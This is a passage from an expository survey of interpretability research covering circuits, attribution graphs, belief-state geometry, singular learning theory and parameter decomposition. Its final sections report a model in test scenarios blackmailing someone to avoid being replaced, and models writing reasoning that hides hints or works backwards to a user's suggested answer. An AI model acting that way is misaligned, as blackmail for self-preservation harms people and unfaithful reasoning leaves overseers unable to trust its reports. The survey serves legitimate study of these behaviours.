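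Miller and colleagues propose matching the ablation to the claim. They illustrate this with a tiny, hand-built transformer that computes what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions. This connection looks essential when its value is set to zero, because that destroys the position information, but irrelevant when its value is replaced with the one from another input, because the positions are the same. Once the researchers judged circuits by the same kind of ablation that the search had used, three automatic search methods each recovered exactly the right circuit.

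Similarly, in the name task, replacing values with their averages over other sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Setting values to zero removes that information, so it also tests how the model knows that a name is due. The two methods may therefore give different scores that are both correct, because they measure different things. This doesn't explain the variation between sentences under a single method, for which Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

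### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They chose the task of answering a multiple-choice question with the right letter, which smaller versions can't do. On a standard set of questions with four options, the 70-billion-parameter model got 68 per cent right and the 7-billion-parameter one 26 per cent, which is close to guessing. The smaller model got 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

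The team studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer, using six topics on which the model does well. Three existing techniques worked at this size. Multiplying each component's output by the unembedding matrix showed which letters it directly promotes, attention patterns showed which tokens each head attends to, and activation patching tested the components' causal effects. The team found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that together supply 80 per cent of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance.

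The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. Earlier heads bring information about the answer's text to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the correct letter heads' queries. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads influence where the name mover heads attend.

The queries and keys were much harder to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues compressed them to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and guessed that these dimensions represent "nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made little difference, which fits this guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

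The heads therefore seem to use list position together with something specific to the usual letters. The researchers wrote pseudocode for them with variables such as "item number", but say that these names are only approximately right and may not predict what happens with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. The heads generalize somewhat, since largely the same ones were responsible on artificial questions that required no factual knowledge. The researchers could find the relevant parts of a large model, but could not describe what passes between them well enough to predict new cases.

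### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Both studies treat a head or a whole MLP layer as one unit, although the same unit may do unrelated things in other contexts. Features are finer units, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes an early attempt to build circuits from them in GPT-2 small. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features in much larger models produce one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

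The first step is to train a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses sparse features, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output, so it can stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at each layer help to predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l holds the values of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D encode and decode the features. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

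Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter because each feature can write to several layers. A model may strengthen the same concept layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, an interaction that the shorter graph doesn't show.

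The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs. Its errors compound because each layer works on the slightly wrong results of earlier ones. For the prompt under study, they add an error node wherever the prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze the normalisation factors and, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021, the attention patterns. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its construction guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

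With these parts fixed, features affect one another linearly. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's value times the weight of the connection, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from features about capitals and 1 from error nodes, half its input comes from the Texas features and a sixth is unexplained.

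Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly, usually reducing the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change some of these groups in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

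### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could first identify the state. In the attribution graph, one path runs from Dallas features to Texas features. Another runs from the word "capital" to features that promote the name of some capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the two explanations are compatible.

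Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

In a stronger test, they took the California features from a version of the prompt that named "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should not have had this effect. For some replacements that weren't US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

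These interventions give less independent evidence about the intermediate features than about the answers. The method holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes.

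### A rhyme prepared in advance

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model represented possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than only after writing most of it.

To test whether these features affected the final word, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the word's probability only when they intervened at the line break token. They conclude that the model prepares possible endings in advance and writes towards them.

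The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. The model may plan more often than that, because the transcoder may lack features for some planned words. The study shows a computation that extends over several output tokens, but the graph explains only one token, the final word, by tracing it back to earlier positions.

### How much the graphs cover

The most demanding measure is how often the replacement model, without error nodes, produces the same next token as the original. With the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the tokens matched on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so this figure isn't an average over ordinary text. It also doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared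 with 11.5 per cent for the small model's transcoder.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is a subjective estimate, and the published cases come from the successful prompts. Ameisen and colleagues write that pruned graphs still "require considerable time and effort to understand".

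On some prompts, error nodes account for nearly everything. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back through the disguised words. The effects of interventions also become harder to predict in later layers. One layer after an intervention, its effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

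Freezing attention causes a different kind of failure, because the graph then omits why heads attend where they do. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches another "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally" as the next word, but not that an induction head attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. On this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues learn less about Claude 3.5 Haiku than the 2021 method revealed about a two-layer model. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label B but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the indirect-object circuit would presumably have the same gap, since most of that circuit's computation determines where the name movers attend.

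Attention scores depend on products of query and key features, so one could divide them among pairs of features, but there may be too many pairs to handle easily. Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features per token, so a single attention score could involve some 55,000 pairs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah began to rework the 2021 equations in terms of features, which no one could extract when he and his colleagues wrote the equations. Barez and colleagues also cover models trained to have sparse attention, which should leave fewer interactions to explain but requires changing the model.

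### Other teams and automatic labels

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for producing the graphs. It computes the edges between features, error nodes, tokens and logits, and lets users change the features and see how the output responds. By August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode Research had published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

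In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reports that four of the teams compared eleven types of transcoder. They released cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Anthropic's fellows supplied transcoders for Qwen3 4B. Lin also repeated the Dallas experiment on the website. Suppressing the Texas step changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changed it to Sacramento. This shows that the method and one of its results aren't limited to Anthropic's models. However, these open models are small, and the site initially limited prompts for Qwen3 4B to 64 tokens, much shorter than many ordinary requests.

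Labelling and grouping features remain the hardest steps to automate. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable, and none of their automatic grouping methods worked well enough for all their cases. AI agents might eventually do more of this work, but famous circuits are poor tests of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and refers to its published heads. An agent could therefore pass by recalling the paper, without investigating GPT-2. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic; Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

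### Why the graphs don't add up to one account

Each attribution graph uses the attention patterns and error nodes of one prompt, so a connection that is strong on one prompt may be absent on another. Connections can also be read from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. For direct paths through the residual stream, the weight between two features is the overlap between the directions the earlier feature writes in and the direction the later one reads from. However, many of these are interference weights, which can be large even between features that are never active together.

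Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer model, this brought many more sensible connections to the top. But the result is zero for any two features that are never active together, whether their connection is an accident or one feature reliably switches the other off. The filter therefore discards some connections that a global account would need.

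Suppression is also hard to see in a single graph, which normally shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To find this mechanism, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Otherwise, they would have had to guess which of millions of inactive features mattered.

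Different features can also be active when the model does the same thing. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This is another case of feature splitting, and larger transcoders made it worse. Grouping the features by hand can hide these differences in one graph, but the right groups vary from prompt to prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

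The researchers obtained a mostly readable global graph for two-digit addition. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and could check how each one responds to every sum. Earlier, working only from samples of text, they had misread a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features involved in refusing requests, because no one can list all the possible inputs.

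## Theories meant to hold for models of any size, 2022 to 2026

Circuits and attribution graphs describe single tasks or prompts, so researchers have to start again for each new model. A theory that held for transformers of any size could spare them some of this work. It would have to define an object found in every model and make a prediction about it that holds in tests on both small and large models. The superposition hypothesis does well in toy models, but researchers have not agreed on how to identify the features of a large one. Four other candidates start from different objects: the probabilities a model has to track, the shape of the loss around its weights, the weights themselves, and small subspaces of its activations.

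### Belief states

A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Predicting the tokens as well as possible requires working out how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These probabilities are called the belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent the belief state in its residual stream, where a linear map could read it out.

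One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Call its hidden states S0 (a 0 comes next), S1 (a 1 comes next) and SR (a random bit comes next). Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third. After each token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here η is the current belief, a row of probabilities. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities sum to one.

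Suppose the first token is 1. Either S1 emitted it, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the process is now in SR, or SR emitted it, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the process is now in S0. Dividing each probability by their sum gives 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0.

| Tokens so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability of 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
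| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs, and the difference matters one step later. If the next token is 0, the sequences become 1 0 0, which must continue with 1, and 0 1 0, which must continue with 0. A model that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information it needs later, so the theory predicts that transformers represent more than their next prediction.

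When a process has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some processes, the reachable points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one of these and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped points closely resembled the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs worked on the rest, but one fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs sent every point to the centre.

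Another process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this geometry only when they combined the residual streams of all layers.

The theory therefore did well in small models trained on data from sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The beliefs it describes are also defined the same way for models of any size, because they depend on the source of the data and not on the model. But nobody knows the hidden states of English. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can describe any source of tokens if it is allowed infinitely many states. This keeps the theory applicable to language but gives researchers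 no particular beliefs to look for. Shai and colleagues also expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict what it would discard.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving ordinary language models artificial sequences. They tested six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the process from the prompt, and their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

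These values are weaker evidence than they appear, because activations retain a lot of information about recent tokens, and a probe can use it to reconstruct the beliefs even if the model doesn't. When Balcells and colleagues used letters drawn independently, with no hidden state to track, the probes still did surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. The amount by which probe performance on the real sequences exceeds this kind of baseline is better evidence, and it correlated with the theory's prediction at 0.59 to 0.86.

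The researchers also replaced the belief in the residual stream at the last ten positions with a different one, and the models' output shifted towards what the new belief implied. But a belief contains the next-token probabilities, and those alone may have caused the shift. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

Tests closer to natural text have given weaker results. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma-2-2B write text while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text represented the ideal beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text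 in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41, so most of the score doesn't depend on having learned the ring. As the theory predicts, the two models were indistinguishable on text before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring can't help.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states on ordinary web text, without planting any. The method groups SAE features, fits a triangle or tetrahedron to each group's activity, and tests whether a point's position inside the shape predicts the next token better than the best single feature. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one of two types of sample. The published results show no passes among the three control groups, although a caption mentions one.

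One of the five, which seems to represent grammatical person, also scored highest for steering the model's output, at 0.42, but a control group scored 0.36. It also failed the prediction test on points well inside its triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Belief-state geometry has passed a test in larger models on artificial sequences, but not yet on the text they normally process. Even a complete success would show what a model represents but not how it calculates the update.

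### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can give the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. The settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε higher form a region, and the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

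If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only a², b can take any value and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Each parameter that the data determine in this way adds 1/2 to λ. In a regular statistical model with d parameters, λ is therefore d/2, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that in general it can be smaller. A low λ means the solution is simple, in that many nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

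Watanabe's free-energy formula shows when simplicity matters:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss of a solution. The free energy F is, up to a constant, the negative log of the probability that Bayesian learning assigns to the region around that solution, so the solution with the lowest F is the most probable.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution has an advantage of 100 from its lower loss but an extra penalty of 40 log n, or about 368, for its complexity, so the simple one is more probable. With 100,000 examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 461, so the complex one is more probable. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. Near that point, a small increase in data can move most of the probability from one solution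 to the other, which resembles the abrupt changes that researchers see in training.

To estimate λ in a real network, researchers add noise to gradient descent so that the weights move around near their trained values, then measure how much the loss rises on average. The more directions the data constrain, the more the loss rises. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer attention-only language model, the type that Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021. They used it to help divide training into stages, in which the model learned bigrams, then longer common sequences, then previous-token heads and finally induction heads. The estimate requires no prior knowledge of these mechanisms, but the researchers needed other evidence to identify what the model learned in each stage.

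*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists several extensions of this work. One varies only selected weights, such as those of a single attention head. In models with known mechanisms, the resulting coefficients separated heads with different roles. Other researchers have applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

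The local learning coefficient is therefore defined for models of any size, and researchers can estimate it in fairly large ones, but an estimate doesn't by itself confirm a prediction about those models. In the two-layer model, researchers could compare the stages with mechanisms they already understood, but they have no comparable check for most of what a 6.9-billion-parameter model does.

The estimate also has technical problems. The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks, so the procedure adds a term that pulls the sampled weights back towards the trained ones. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that this pull must be weak enough to let the weights explore the minimum but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring ones. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural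 Network at Random* (2025) criticises the term as ad hoc and the sampling as slow. It proposes measuring volume by how much the model's outputs change instead of how much its loss rises, which also works far from a minimum. Another problem is that the free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. The stages in the two-layer model suggest that λ remains informative despite this difference, but don't show that training follows the formula.

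A more basic objection is that λ measures how complex a solution is, not what it computes. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms but could have the same coefficient. Researchers can respond by taking several measurements. Besides coefficients for single heads, they use susceptibilities, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a way to connect a model's structure to its data. These measurements can show which parts of a network develop together or depend on the same kinds of text, but not how those parts produce the output.

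### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights themselves into mechanisms. It writes the weights as a sum of components, with the aim that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

In the pentagon network from "Toy Models of Superposition", for example, the matrix W has two rows and five columns. It is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one feature's column and has zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, the product Wx depends only on the first matrix, so deleting the other four does not change it. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, would split W into only two parts, each mixing several features.

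Braun and colleagues introduced a method for finding such components in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues published a version that needs less compute later that year. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues report that these methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including some that act on features in superposition or don't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. One earlier study used the methods to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

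The 2026 method divides each weight matrix into many small pieces:

W ≈ sum over c of U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction, V_c, and writes to another, U_c. The pieces are trained to add up to the model's weights while each does as little as possible. As few pieces as possible should matter on any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

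The phrase "in any combination" makes this a demanding test. Suppose that, on some input, one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, even though removing only one would shift the logit by 5. The previous method tried random combinations and could easily miss such cases. The new one searches for the combination that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. Wang and colleagues used a similar worst-case search on their circuit in GPT-2 small, but only to test the circuit after they had found it.

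This requirement should also discourage feature splitting. If two parts read the same direction, both act whenever the input contains it, so neither can be ignored just because the context differs. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders and a better tradeoff between the number of active parts and reconstruction accuracy.

Researchers decomposed the weights of a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a little over half the size of GPT-2 small. Many of the pieces in its attention layers span several heads, including pieces that attend to the previous token, which may explain why some heads are hard to interpret individually. The researchers also traced how the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Networks of every size have weight matrices, and results on toy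 models support the approach, but this model is still far smaller than a frontier model.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which one corresponds to mechanisms the model uses. They also argue that Bushnaq and colleagues' method works poorly in deep models because it learns partly from changes in the final output, many layers away. Their alternative pairs each piece of a weight matrix with a feature in the activations, and learns from the output of that one matrix.

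They compared the methods on one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In one test, they gave a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to pick out the odd one. For the pieces from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 per cent of the time with the new method and 20 per cent with the older one, which is no better than guessing. The new method also found pieces in GPT-2 small that match known parts of the indirect-object circuit, such as its induction and S-inhibition heads.

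Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method, ran this test on only a single matrix in each model. Unlike the older method, theirs doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination. They dropped these requirements because the effects on the results were mixed or negative. Without them, the pieces only have to reproduce what the matrix does on sampled text. This makes the method similar to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues describe as a special case of their approach. So far, researchers have reached larger models partly by relaxing the requirements for a decomposition.

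Bushnaq and colleagues can answer the first objection by saying that their requirements rule out many decompositions. They consider components that meet every requirement to be strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but add that this assumes such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

### Algorithmic cores

Separately trained models can do the same task with different weights, so in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what such models have in common. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of the activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. To find it, Schiffman looks for directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output.

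The first test used three one-layer transformers trained on a Markov chain with four states, each with its own token. Keeping only the core, 3 of the 64 dimensions, left the models' accuracy at 75 per cent, the best possible. Removing the core reduced it to between 22 and 28 per cent, around the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The three cores pointed in almost unrelated directions but contained nearly the same information, so in Trott's terms they corresponded in function but not in location in activation space. Schiffman also fitted a linear map to how each core changes from one token to the next. The maps' eigenvalues were close to those of the chain's transition matrix, for example 0.48 to 0.50 where the true value is 0.50.

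Much of this could follow from the task. Probabilities for four tokens must add up to one, so they vary in only three dimensions. If a core only records the current token, a linear map fitted to its changes will also have the chain's eigenvalues, because the tokens follow the chain. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found that transformers with random internal weights, in which only the embeddings had been trained, also solve algorithmic tasks in low-dimensional subspaces. A low-dimensional subspace alone therefore does not show that training has built a particular algorithm into the layers.

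Schiffman's results for addition modulo 53 are more informative, since the method didn't start from any hypothesis about circles. As three two-layer transformers began to generalise, their activations for successive answers became related by rotations. The models used different frequencies, as expected from earlier work. The method recovered the known circular representation, but it didn't show which procedure the models follow, because the Clock and the Pizza both use circles.

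With further training under weight decay, the cores also grew from about 15 to 60 dimensions, although around 15 to 20 were still enough for the task. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the models had learned to generalise, the cores stayed at about 15. The larger cores contained redundant copies of the computation, so a model may be easier to interpret soon after it learns a task than at the end of training.

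Schiffman found that in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, a single direction controls whether the model continues a phrase such as "The key to the cabinets" with a singular or a plural verb. Reversing it made the models produce agreement errors throughout longer texts. One objection is that Schiffman searched for directions that affect one number, the difference between the plural and singular verbs' logits, usually near the end of the model, where there might be only one such direction to find. Schiffman replies that one number can still depend on several directions because the layers are non-linear. Schiffman also reports that the direction given by the unembedding matrix was not both necessary and sufficient for the verb choice, while the direction found by the search was.

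A later version of the paper extends the result to models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and adds the indirect-object task. A core at the last token could reverse the model's answer, but removing it reduced performance only slightly. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman removed a core at the repeated name together with one at the last token, 16 to 143 dimensions in total. When the repeated-name core changed, a linear map predicted 77 per cent of the last-token core's response. A map taken from a different model still predicted 60 per cent on average. This is the paper's best evidence that different language models share part of a procedure as well as a representation, though only for one narrow task.

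In the February 2026 version, Schiffman warned that no one had tested whether cores stay small in complex multi-step reasoning, and that it "remains to be seen" whether the approach scales to the complexity of current language models. The later version covers larger models, but a researcher must still choose a task and a precise question before looking for a core. For subject–verb agreement, the question can be which of two verb forms the model prefers. A long answer to an open-ended request involves many choices at once, and Schiffman acknowledges that it isn't obvious in advance which shared structures to look for in such cases.

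## Explaining long and open-ended outputs, 2025 and 2026

People mostly use frontier models for answers that are many sentences long. These answers are hard to explain partly because the models are large, but also because open-ended requests, unlike addition problems, have no complete list of inputs and no known rule for checking the answers.

Generation is also hard to explain because a chance choice of token early in an answer can change everything after it. If an answer contains just 20 points at which the model is equally likely to go either of two ways, about a million answers are possible. Frontier models have also been trained further as assistants, unlike GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are the subjects of much of the research on circuits.

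An attribution graph explains one token, so a 5,000-token answer needs 5,000 graphs. At an hour per graph, a researcher working 40 hours a week would need nearly two and a half years to study them. The graphs would still leave the links between tokens unexplained, because each graph takes the earlier tokens as given. The graph for token 3,000 might show that the model wrote "therefore" because of an equation two paragraphs earlier, but not why it wrote the equation. About 12.5 million pairs of tokens could be linked in this way, and tracing all of them would explain only the one answer the model happened to give.

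### Sentences instead of tokens

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that the sentence is a better unit than the token for studying reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model, and picked ten maths questions that it gets right between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each question, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

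One way to measure how much a sentence matters is to interrupt the model before and after it and force an answer each time. But this underrates a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet when it has to answer. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare the final answers. From the first set, they leave out the runs in which the model simply writes a similar sentence again. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

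sum over answers a of p(a without it) × ln(p(a without it) / p(a with it))

For example, suppose the model reaches the right answer in 30 per cent of runs without the sentence and in 90 per cent with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0. Scoring every sentence of an average solution takes around 14,400 runs.

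In one example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, so the model first worked toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer immediately would have missed this turning point.

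Across the 20 solutions, sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier steps were more important than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, and had the largest effect on forced answers. The two measures probably differ because an earlier plan often makes the calculation inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model and found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, doubt or check. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. Receiver-head attention and the effects of blocking agreed only weakly with resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.22 and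 0.20 (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers consider the second figure substantial, since resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things, but both correlations are too low for attention to replace resampling yet. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets from receiver heads, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

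Resampling predicts how one model would continue one solution with or without a given sentence. For a new problem, it suggests only that plans and doubts are likely to matter, and researchers would have to resample to find out which ones. It treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't explain how the model produces any sentence, and it uses no results from small models. An essay also has no final answer to count, but Bogdan and colleagues offer another measure, which is whether one sentence makes a later sentence with a particular meaning more likely.

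In *Thought Branches*, also from 2025, largely the same researchers applied resampling to a decision without a numerical answer. They used scenarios in which a model acting as an office assistant sometimes blackmails someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so. The model often repeated an idea after the researchers removed it, so they resampled repeatedly until it stopped coming back. Important plans were hard to remove permanently, but removing them had large effects.

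### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

The self-preservation result shows that a model's stated reason may not be what drives its decision. Other researchers tested this by putting something in the prompt to influence the answer and checking whether the model mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always "(A)". This pushed models towards answering "(A)" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints about the answer. When models used the hints, the rate at which they acknowledged it was often below 20 per cent. Bogdan and colleagues cite both studies as reasons for examining a model's internals as well as its text.

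Lindsey and colleagues found a related case with attribution graphs. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and said they had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation leading to 4, but the graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it.

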